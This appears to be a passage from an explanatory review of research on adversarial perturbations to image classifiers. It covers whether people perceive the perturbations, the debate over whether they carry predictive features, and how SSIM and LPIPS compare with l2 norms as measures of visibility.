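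In another condition, both available answers were wrong. A person might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a norm of 40 levels, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, people chose the attack's target more often than chance. Poor visibility alone can't explain this, because it wouldn't make people prefer one wrong answer to the other.

Perturbations may influence people's answers even when viewing isn't brief. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, they made errors 13.5% of the time with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an upright perturbation of 32 levels may partly cover the features that distinguish the two animals, which a flipped one would be less likely to do.

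### Forced choices with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and gave participants no time limit. People seldom misclassify such images when they see them one at a time, so the researchers showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. Because both versions come from the same photograph, it gives no reason to prefer either one, and even a slight influence of the perturbation can show up in the choices.

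They ran three experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 people. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the version the networks favoured, averaged over the four budgets. Guessing would give 50%.

| The two versions of the photograph | Question | Choices that matched the networks |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | Which is more cat-like? | 53–55% |
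| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 55–57% |
| An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like) | 55–57% |

Each design rules out a different alternative explanation. In the cat experiment, an attack could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The mirrored perturbation has the same norms as the original, but people might choose whichever image looks more distorted. In the experiment with two targets, the same pair of images appears with both questions, so someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted image would give the same answer to both and match the networks only half the time.

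A separate test of the mirrored perturbations is directly relevant to the norms. People saw more distortion in the image with the original perturbation than in the one with its mirror image, although the two perturbations have exactly the same size under every lp norm. (Further analysis indicated that distortion did not drive the choices about category.)

The bias grew with the budget but was detectable even at 2 levels. At that budget, in the experiment with two targets, people's choices matched the attack's target 52% of the time. The outputs of a network that was not used to make the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but very small, and measuring it took hundreds of participants.

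Forced choices can also make people seem to agree with a network more than they do. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could predict the labels that networks give to many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, finding that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and from the answers on offer, and agreement fell almost to chance when these factors were controlled. Those experiments mostly used images with obvious changes, but the objection partly applies to subtle perturbations too, because a person who picks the greyer of two pictures as more "elephant-like" has used information in the perturbation without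 seeing an elephant.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, with those from self-attention networks, which can combine distant parts directly. Both kinds of perturbation had the same l∞ budget of 16 levels, but people found the self-attention version more like the target category 60–63% of the time. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often in line with edges in the photograph, and people were slightly more likely to choose whichever perturbation had more edges.

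Both studies made their perturbations with standard models, but the perturbations are not typical of such models because the researchers attacked several networks together. For the smaller budgets, they also made the perturbations work after random rotation, shifting and rescaling of the image. Both steps favour patterns that many networks respond to, much as Menn and colleagues' averaging does. Elsayed and colleagues noticed in one example that a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked less like a dog as they reduced the number of networks.

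### Perturbations from adversarially trained models

Perturbations from an adversarially trained model have much larger effects. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues described earlier, these perturbations changed most answers at an l2 norm of 30, while those from a standard model with the same ResNet-50 design had almost no effect. Random guessing among the nine categories would match an attack's target 11% of the time.

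The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* puts these norms in context. The table gives l2 norms for 224×224 colour images with values from 0 to 1. The second column shows how much each value would change if a perturbation with that norm were spread evenly over the image.

| l2 norm | Levels per value | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Budget used to train the most effective model |
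| 9 | 6 | People first choose the target category more than 10% of the time |
| 30 | 20 | People choose the target 60% of the time; random noise has almost no effect on their answers |
| 132 | 87 | Median distance between two natural images |
| 388 | 255 | Largest possible distance |

Random noise with a norm of 30 barely affected people's answers. They made errors on 13.4% of noisy images and 11.6% of clean ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Gaziv and colleagues call 30 the approximate human threshold for random perturbations, but this is the threshold for naming the wrong animal. Noise of this size, about 20 levels per value, is easy to see.

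Measured in l2, an altered image is still far closer to its source than to a typical photograph of its new category. Suppose a photograph of a dog is 132 from a photograph of a cat, the median distance. If an attack moves the dog by 30, the result is at least 102 from the cat photograph, yet most people may now call it a cat. The distance between photographs also explains why blending in a real photograph of the target had no effect within the same limit. Moving 30 of the 132 units towards the cat photograph makes a blend that is 77% dog and 23% cat, and much of that 23% is background and other details that don't help anyone recognise a cat. A perturbation made with the adversarially trained model can use all 30 units to change features that matter for the category.

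How well perturbations steered people's answers depended on how robust the model was, in line with the intermediate optimum that Srinivas and colleagues found. Perturbations from models trained with l2 budgets of 3 and 10 steered answers reliably, passing the 10% mark at norms of about 9 and 11. Those from a model trained with a budget of 1 were much less effective. Gaziv and colleagues also judged, by looking at the images, that models trained with l∞ budgets worked less well than those trained with l2 budgets.

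The effect held across different kinds of source images. People chose the target 51% of the time when the source images came from a different collection of photographs of the same animals, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. The rate was 70% when the attack started from pure noise, but the resulting images were not convincing for some categories.

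People were still less sensitive than the models. Gaziv and colleagues tested each set of perturbations on a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as they changed this network's. People also had to choose from a fixed list of nine animals, so someone who saw a dog with some cat-like fur had to pick one or the other.

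### How closely do robust models match people?

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested the link between robust models and biological vision in macaque monkeys. They recorded from small groups of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and fitted a network to those recordings overnight. The next day, they showed the monkeys images they had altered using the network, aiming to raise activity at one recording site without affecting the others.

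One site responded to the unaltered images with 54 to 294 spikes per second. The perturbed versions raised its average to 514, with little change at the other sites. The researchers describe these perturbations as nearly imperceptible, though they judged this by eye. Barely visible changes can therefore strongly affect a late stage of visual processing in a primate, but the researchers did not test whether the monkeys mistook the objects for something else. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) finds a similar contrast between robust and standard models, using brain scans of people and perturbations that were mostly too small for people to notice.

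The strongest evidence against a close match comes from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet models, trained with an l∞ budget of 4/255, and searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of the models would confidently label differently, such as "lion" and "race car". The generator kept the pictures object-like, and no norm constraint kept them close to a source photograph. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

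People largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. On images designed to test it against another model, each of the four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These rates did not change when the viewers were unanimous or said they were certain.

Those percentages look worse than they are, because the design forces the four models' scores to average 50%. The two models behind an image always give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. One model could still have scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model that categorised images as people do would have scored about 86%, but none of the four came close.

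Their test of 17 other robust models avoids this problem because they did not use those models to make the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models that resisted attacks better did not agree with people any more closely.

These results are compatible with the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023. A model can respond to enough of the same features as people to turn a dog into a recognisable cat, even if its boundary between the two categories differs from theirs. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and the generated images were not limited to that distance. Reznik and colleagues also tested only l∞-trained models, which had been less effective than l2-trained models at influencing people's answers in the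 earlier study.

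## Are structured perturbations more meaningful than noise?

A perturbation that gives a dog a cat's face seems more meaningful than one that adds grain. Researchers who call a perturbation "meaningful" or "semantic" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A perturbation is readable if a person can name what it shows or changes, such as a stroke that closes the top of a 4. It is predictive if it contains a pattern that helps a model label ordinary images correctly. It is realistic if similar changes are likely to occur in the images a classifier is used on, for example because the lighting changes.

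The faint pattern in the earlier toy example made each value in a cat picture 0.01 lighter on average. It is predictive, but nobody could interpret it. The grain that a camera adds in dim light is realistic, but it depicts nothing and carries no information about the category.

### The case for editing shape, colour and texture

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Structure Matters* that attackers need small perturbations only because noise quickly makes an image look unnatural. If people recognise an image mainly by its spatial structure, an attack that preserves this structure can make larger changes and still leave the image looking natural.

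Their attack divides the pixel values in each colour channel into a few equal ranges and changes every value in a range by the same amount. With three channels and two ranges per channel, six numbers describe the whole perturbation. In their example, changing values this way by up to 20 levels leaves a photograph looking natural, while random noise with the same limit makes it look dirty.

The premise about structure is reasonable, but ranges of pixel values correspond only roughly to objects. Suppose a clear sky brightens gradually from 120 to 135, and the boundary between two ranges is at 128. The attack can lower the values below 128 by 20 levels and raise the rest by 20, which creates a false edge of about 40 levels across a smooth area. The tone controls in a photo editor make smoother changes of this kind, so the attack is somewhat realistic, but it doesn't usually add anything a viewer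 could name.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, base their argument on realistic failures instead. A classifier in use will meet objects that differ in shape, position, pose or colour from those in its training images. These differences often have large pixel norms, so a test that allows only small-norm perturbations leaves them out.

To produce such changes without programming each one by hand, the attack uses BigGAN, a network that generates pictures by passing random numbers through a series of layers. Changes to the early layers affect coarse properties such as an object's shape, and changes to the late layers affect fine texture. The attack adjusts the values passing between layers, gradually raising the limit on the total adjustment, until a classifier gives a wrong label chosen in advance. In one case, the classifier's answer changed from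 "volcano" to "goldfish" after the attack darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava and put a rocky outcrop in the foreground.

The table gives the average size of the adjustment that changed each classifier's answer. A higher number means the classifier withstood larger adjustments. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | All layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
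|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, standard | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (l2) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (l∞) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that adversarial training against pixel perturbations is counterproductive. Their figures support this only for coarse changes, where the adversarially trained models withstood about a third as much perturbation as the standard ones. When the attack could use every layer, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s withstood more than eight times as much as the standard one.

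The approach also still uses an l2 norm, calculated on the generator's internal values, to measure the size of an adjustment. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that adjustments of similar size can look very different depending on which values change.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a failure is likely because the change that causes it looks plausible. The attack searches for the most damaging adjustment, which chance would rarely produce. If the generator had 10,000 adjustable values, a random adjustment of the same size would typically move only about a hundredth as far in the direction the search found. A successful search therefore proves only that a plausible-looking picture can fool the classifier. To estimate how often real pictures will fool it, a researcher would have to collect photographs from the place where the classifier will work, or draw changes at random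 from a good model of how those photographs vary.

### When the model's new answer is right

An attack that edits the content of a picture may change its correct label, and then the classifier's new answer may be right.

Dunn and colleagues assumed that small edits would keep the label, then had a person check each picture. The labeller didn't know the purpose of the study and chose among four descriptions: the picture shows the original category, it shows something else, it is unclear, or it shows nothing meaningful. One edit changed a classifier's answer from "Komodo dragon" to "overskirt", and the labeller no longer thought "Komodo dragon" was the best description. The researchers left such pictures out of their main results.

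This check is much better than none, but it has two weaknesses. The labeller confirmed the label of the unaltered picture before judging the altered one beside it, which can bias the second judgement. Sharif and colleagues avoided this by using separate groups. The answer "something else" also doesn't record what the person saw, so we can't tell from it whether the classifier's new label was right.

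A fairer test would show the altered pictures, mixed with unaltered ones, to people who have not seen the sources. They would choose among the source's label, the classifier's new label, "something else" and "unclear". Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on 100 pictures. If people choose the source's label on 60, the classifier's new label on 25 and "unclear" on 15, the attack has found 60 clear errors. In the 25 cases, the classifier responded to a change that people also saw. Without people's labels, a researcher would count all 100 as errors, and the classifier that tracked the content most closely could look the least robust.

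Structure can also make a change easier to notice, as the border of the faded square on the panda probably did in the threshold experiment by Sen and colleagues. Advocates of semantic attacks can reply that the change doesn't need to go unnoticed, since people looking at an ordinary photograph have no source image to compare it with. That is a good reply if the aim is to test reliability, but it doesn't support a claim that the changes are imperceptible. The user studies of recolouring and warping gave little support for that claim either.

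### Can noise be predictive?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations that look like noise often contain patterns that predict the label, but that people can't recognize these patterns.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

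$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the toy example, the faint pattern has a correlation of 0.97 with the label. An l∞ attack of size 0.02 reverses this to −0.97, so the pattern is useful but not robust. The visible patch's correlation falls only from 0.9 to 0.8 under the same attack, so the patch is both useful and robust.

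To find out whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all seem to have the wrong label:

1. Train a standard model on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every category to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, every cat gets the label "deer".
3. Perturb the image within an l2 budget of 0.5 so that the model gives the wrong label.
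4. Store the perturbed image with that wrong label. To a person, it is still a cat, and the label "deer" is a mistake.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images only, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

A second version of the experiment used nine groups of animals from ImageNet and a budget of 3. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test images the networks classified correctly. Guessing would give 10% in the first experiment and 11% in the second.

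| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, a network that learned from the visible content would have learned to call cats "deer" and would get almost every test image wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

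In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead removed the fragile patterns by rebuilding each training image to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained model used. A network trained in the standard way on these images had 21.9% accuracy under l2 attacks of 0.5, compared with 0% for one trained on the originals. Adversarial training reached 70.9%, so standard training on the rebuilt images provided only part of that robustness.

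### Three objections from 2019

The journal *Distill* published a set of replies to the paper, several of them with new experiments.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, which would make the result less surprising. Goh took ten features from a robust linear model and trained a classifier on those alone. With random wrong labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so robust features explain part of that result. (The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%; Goh gives 88%, which is the ImageNet figure.) With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. As Goh concluded, the objection weakens the random-label result but not the fixed-rule result.

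*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it labelled about 63% of the test images correctly, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. If the first network calls a horse on grass a "frog", the new network can learn its association between green backgrounds and frogs, which is often useful.

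Ilyas and colleagues replied that this supports their view, because a second network can recover useful features from the first one's outputs only if the first one used them. In Wallace's experiment, the information also entered through the labels, which came from a network's predictions on the pictures. Under the fixed rule, the label depends only on the original category, so information about the features the first network associates with deer can enter only through the perturbation. Distillation describes how that information reaches the new network, but it doesn't show that the perturbation is meaningless.

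Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that carry no such information. The attack fools one network f while keeping ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, close to the correct answer y:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

If a perturbation contained patterns that real deer share, the other ten networks should respond to them too. The second term therefore pushes the attack towards weaknesses that only f has. Nakkiran compared this attack with ordinary PGD at the same budgets. The fourth column shows how often the perturbation also made a newly trained network predict the target label, and the last column shows the accuracy on ordinary images after training under the fixed rule.

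| Budget | Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a new network | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ of 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| l∞ of 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| l2 of 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| l2 of 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The norm thus does not distinguish a predictive perturbation from one that only exploits an error in the network, because both can have the same norm budget and fool that network equally often.

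Nakkiran also trained a network to separate almost entirely black pictures from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could withstand an l∞ perturbation of 0.9. The network memorised the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Adversarial examples can therefore arise without fragile but useful patterns in the data.

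In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that adversarial examples can come from such errors and said they had never meant to rule this out. They claimed that a model that uses fragile patterns would still be vulnerable after the errors were removed. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this narrower claim, but they do rule out the broader one that the original paper's title suggests, that every adversarial perturbation is predictive.

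### Work since 2019

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) examines how common each kind of perturbation is. It first repeats the earlier experiments, with similar results. Training on PGD perturbations gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule, while training on perturbations of Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

Crawford and colleagues then scored individual perturbations. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different random starts and measured how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the perturbation moved the output as far as swapping in a real image of the new category would, and a score near 0 means the output barely moved. They call perturbations with very low scores adversarial bugs. The table shows the share of successful CIFAR-10 perturbations that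 scored below 0.1.

| l∞ budget | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

For a standard model, then, most successful perturbations of one level are bugs, but at the usual budget of eight levels, almost none are. The perturbations people are least likely to see are also the least likely to be predictive.

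Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured images carrying perturbations of Nakkiran's kind, the network returned to the source image's label 86% of the time. With ordinary PGD perturbations, it kept the wrong label 95% of the time. A perturbation that works only on an exact set of pixels is unlikely to matter for a camera in the street, so there is little reason to call bugs realistic either.

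The score treats a pattern as a feature of the data if four similar networks respond to it, but networks with the same design and training images could share a mistake. Crawford and colleagues expect most perturbations to lie somewhere between the two extremes.

Two other recent papers use superposition to try to explain why a predictive perturbation would look like noise. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so that activating one feature slightly activates others. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising the activation of each by 0.05 raises the activation of "cat" by 0.5. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that attacks exploit this overlap, which would make the perturbation a mixture of many small, unrelated changes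 that looks like noise to us.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they measured superposition only indirectly, and that measure was also lower in more robust models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on a small network from the overlaps between its features. The attacks that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

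If this account is right for large networks, some perturbations consist of parts that would each be predictive in other contexts, though the parts show nothing together. These perturbations would fall between useful patterns and plain errors.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of the fragile features models use respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This would be consistent with people recognising objects in Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn from them a good general description of images that also works for other tasks. The experiment with mislabelled images can't settle this, because it measures success only at the original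 labelling task.

### Do perturbations fall on the parts that matter?

A perturbation might also count as meaningful because of where it falls in the image. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) asked whether attacks change the regions a classifier relies on, and whether limiting SSIM instead of a norm makes this more likely.

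They attacked MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on the ImageNet validation photographs, and set each attack's strength so that it nearly always succeeded. They found the important regions with GradCAM++, which computes a heat map of the areas that contributed most to a network's answer. To find the damaged regions, they compared each altered image with the original, patch by patch, and marked the pixels where SSIM had fallen noticeably. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie in an important region, and recall is the share of the important region that was marked.

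| Attack | Precision | Recall | Share of picture marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (l∞) | 0.161 | 0.976 | 98% |
| One-step l2 attack | 0.198 | 0.775 | 67% |
| PGD, l∞ | 0.133 | 0.250 | 32% |
| PGD, l2 | 0.167 | 0.259 | 30% |
| SSIM-guided | 0.358 | 0.084 | 4.5% |

The fast gradient sign method marked almost the whole picture, so its precision of 0.161 is close to the share of the picture that counts as important. An attack that ignored the content would score about the same, which makes 0.161 a useful baseline. l2 PGD scored only slightly higher, at 0.167, while the SSIM-guided attack scored roughly twice the baseline.

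Pochimireddy and colleagues conclude that SSIM guidance makes perturbations target the important regions. Their results show a preference for those regions, but 64% of the marked pixels were outside them, and the attack left more than 90% of the important area unmarked.

Two features of the design make even the preference hard to interpret. First, SSIM is used both to limit the attack and to locate the damage. It penalises noise heavily in smooth areas, so when an l2 attack adds faint noise to a sky, SSIM marks much of it as damaged. Second, the SSIM-guided attack damaged far less of the picture. A weak perturbation crosses the damage threshold only where it is strongest, which could raise its precision whatever formula guided it. The researchers did vary the threshold and reported an advantage of two to three times, but they didn't compare perturbations of the same size.

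Perfect precision would not make a perturbation readable or predictive. Random grain confined to a dog's face would have perfect precision because it falls entirely on an important region, but it depicts nothing. GradCAM++ also identifies the regions that influence a network's output, which may differ from those a person relies on.

### A rock shaped like a dog

One edit by Dunn and colleagues changed a classifier's answer from "mountain tent" to "Norwich terrier". The edit flattened the mountain range and added what they call "a suspiciously dog-shaped rock formation".

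The edit is readable, since a viewer can point to the rock and say what it resembles. It may also be predictive, because a dog's outline helps identify dogs in ordinary photographs. A researcher could test this by making many such edits, labeling the edited images "Norwich terrier", training a new network on them and testing it on photographs of real terriers. If people who saw only the edited picture also called it a terrier, the classifier's answer would be right and the attack would have failed.

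There is little reason to call the edit realistic. Some rocks look like dogs, but the search added this one because it changed the classifier's answer. The example therefore can't show how often a photograph of a real campsite would cause the same mistake.

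## Do learned similarity measures do better than l2?

The l2 norm ranks weak and strong versions of one kind of noise fairly well, but it often fails when comparing different kinds of change. SSIM and LPIPS might do better because they compare patterns instead of individual pixel values. Of the two, only LPIPS is a learned measure, since it uses a neural network trained on photographs while SSIM is a fixed formula.

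### How SSIM works

Wang, Bovik and two colleagues introduced SSIM in 2004. It compares two images x and y through a small window, typically 11 pixels wide, that slides over both. At each position the formula uses the mean pixel value in each window (μx and μy), the two variances (σx² and σy²) and the covariance σxy, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

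The left fraction compares brightness and equals 1 if the means are equal. The right fraction compares contrast and pattern. It equals 1 if both windows have the same pattern at the same strength, is near 0 if their patterns are strong but unrelated, and is negative if one window looks like a photographic negative of the other. C1 and C2 are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, that keep the fractions stable in dark or plain areas. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

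The earlier example of brightening and random noise, each of 8 levels, shows how this differs from a norm. Brightening a window with a mean of 128 affects only the left fraction, and the score is 0.998. Random noise adds 64 to the variance but, on average, leaves the covariance at σ², so the right fraction becomes

$$\frac{2\sigma^2+58.5}{2\sigma^2+64+58.5}$$

The SSIM score is 0.48 in a perfectly plain sky, where σ is 0, and 0.98 in grass with a σ of 40. SSIM therefore gives three different scores to changes with the same l2 norm, and their order is sensible because people see noise more easily in a sky than in grass.

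However, SSIM can fall sharply when an image moves slightly. If black and white stripes one pixel wide shift by one pixel, the covariance changes sign and the score falls to nearly −1, although the stripes look the same. In a less extreme case, Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 between the original horse image and the slightly rotated and shifted version that a classifier labelled "truck".

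### Two animals and a noisy copy

SSIM can also be high when the content differs. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a copy with random noise. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the score was 0.95 for the swap and 0.87 for a noisy copy.

This can happen because the score is an average over windows. If a new face lowers the average score to 0.5 in 10% of the windows and the rest score 1, the whole picture still scores 0.95. Noise lowers the score in every window, so it can reduce the overall score more.

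These examples show that a high SSIM doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its label. They are weaker evidence about visibility, since people would notice both the new face and the noise. But SSIM also did poorly as a measure of visibility in the threshold experiment by Sen and colleagues. When Fezza and colleagues had people grade images, SSIM's ranking matched the grades slightly less well than l2's did.

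### How LPIPS works

LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the activity inside a neural network when it processes each image. The network is one that has learned to recognise objects, such as AlexNet. At each position in a layer it produces a list of activations, one for each pattern that the layer responds to. The distance takes four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet).
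2. At each position, scale the list of activations to a length of 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's and add up the squared differences.
4. Average these sums over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

For example, scaling turns activations of (3, 4, 0) into (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the other image gives (6, 8, 0), the scaled list is the same and the difference is zero, because scaling keeps only the proportions between activations. If it gives (0, 4, 3), the scaled list is (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the squared difference is 0.72.

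Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, take the square root of the total. With ĝ for the scaled activations at layer l, which is w positions wide and h high, their distance is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_{\text{positions}}\left\|\hat g_l(x_1)-\hat g_l(x_2)\right\|_2^2}$$

This is still an l2 distance, but between network activations instead of pixel values. With AlexNet it can't exceed √10, or about 3.2, because the activations are never negative and the squared distance between two non-negative vectors of length 1 is at most 2.

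The original LPIPS has no square root and multiplies each activation by a learned weight. The weights are trained on BAPPS, a collection of 64×64 patches. People saw a reference patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the reference. Training adjusts the weights so that the distances predict those choices. Papers often call both versions of the measure LPIPS, but their values are not on the same scale.

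### 14,000 judgements

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS predicts when people notice adversarial perturbations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second. They then said whether the two images were the same or different. In most pairs, one image was a photograph and the other was an adversarial version of it. When the images were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

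The study used seven attacks at three strengths each. The five conventional ones were l∞ and l2 attacks, stAdv's warping, ReColorAdv (which replaces each colour with a similar one), and an attack on the frequency values that a JPEG file stores. The researchers designed the other two, PPGD and LPA, which limit the LPIPS distance. People gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The last column of the table shows how often each attack fooled a classifier trained to resist that attack.

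| Attack | Limits | Pairs judged different | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 2, 4, 8 levels | 7%, 11%, 39% | 30.4%, 44.3%, 55.7% |
| l2 | 600, 1,200, 2,400 (0–255 scale) | 8%, 12%, 51% | 40.6%, 59.0%, 88.5% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% | 19.5%, 25.2%, 44.0% |
| stAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% | 28.1%, 34.7%, 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% | 14.8%, 30.8%, 71.1% |
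| PPGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% | 47.9%, 68.6%, 91.8% |
| LPA | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% | 76.5%, 98.4%, 100% |

For each attack and limit, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people judged different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS was computed with AlexNet. The correlation for l2, which is shown in a chart without an exact figure, was weaker than this and weaker even than the correlation for LPIPS computed with an untrained network. Part of the advantage over l2 must therefore come from the way a network combines neighbouring pixels rather than from anything it has learned about objects.

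This is the best evidence that a learned measure can compare different kinds of change. It is also a fairer test than the one by Sen and colleagues, in which network features did worse than l2.

The correlation of 0.94 was calculated from averages. With only 21 of them, one for each combination of seven attacks and three limits, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.86 to 0.98. Each average covers more than a hundred pairs, so differences between photographs largely cancel out. Those differences can be large, as the thresholds for the panda and the cat showed, so a researcher can't tell from this correlation whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph.

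The table also allows a direct test of LPIPS, because PPGD and LPA have the same LPIPS limits. People noticed LPA's images about twice as often at limits of 0.25 and 1, and three times as often at 0.5. If LPIPS measured visibility exactly, the two attacks would be equally visible whenever both used their full limit.

At a given level of visibility, l2 attacks were the strongest of the five conventional kinds. People noticed the largest l2 and JPEG attacks equally often, in 51% of pairs, but the l2 attack succeeded twice as often. So an l2 limit can produce strong and fairly subtle attacks, even though l2 is poor at comparing their visibility with that of other changes. (Each attack faced a different classifier, so some of the gap may reflect how well training worked against each one.)

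### LPIPS as a limit on attacks

A measure that follows perception could replace the norm budget. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), and say they were the first to apply LPIPS and SSIM to adversarial examples. They seem to be right about LPIPS, but Sharif and colleagues had already used SSIM to shape their attacks in 2018.

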